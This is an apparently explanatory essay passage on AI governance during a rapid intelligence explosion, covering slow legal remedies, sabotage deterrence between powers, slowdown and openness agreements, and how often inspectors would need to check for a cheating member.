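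The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a judge did not order remedies until almost five years later. A takeoff lasting a year would be over before a case like that came to trial. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more generally that people would have to deal with the resulting problems far faster than human institutions are designed to work. But governments can act much more quickly when they see a threat to national security. In the 2008 debate, Carl Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the issues would leave such a project in private hands.

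Countries may also act without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a standoff they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each power would sabotage any rival's attempt to gain sole control through AI. The threat of sabotage could deter an obvious attempt, but it works less well against a software breakthrough that outsiders do not notice until the leader has protected itself. A false alarm could also start a war.

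Other proposals aim to slow AI development itself. Kokotajlo, now director of the AI Futures Project, and many co-authors published "AI 2040," a plan for delaying superintelligence. In an interview with him, Lawfare described the plan's central idea as great openness between the United States and China about AI research, to prevent a race.

Slowing AI development shrinks the capability gap that a lead of a given length produces. If capability would have doubled every month and an agreement makes it double every year, a three-month lead makes the leader about 1.2 times as capable as the follower instead of 8 times, even if the follower learns nothing new. Openness shortens the lead. An agreement that does both gives everyone less to fear from being second, which should make the agreement easier to keep.

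The danger is that one member cheats. In the scenario with emulated minds, Yudkowsky doubted that a country could trust all its partners not to hide a trick that made their own minds faster. Suppose all members start level and agree to let capability double only once a year, but one secretly doubles it every month. Inspectors who check every three months could find the cheat almost seven times as capable as the others. If they check every month, the cheat would be less than twice as capable. They would have to check even more often if a cheat could double its capability every week. Inspectors can find and count large data centres, but it is much harder to tell what the chips inside are computing.
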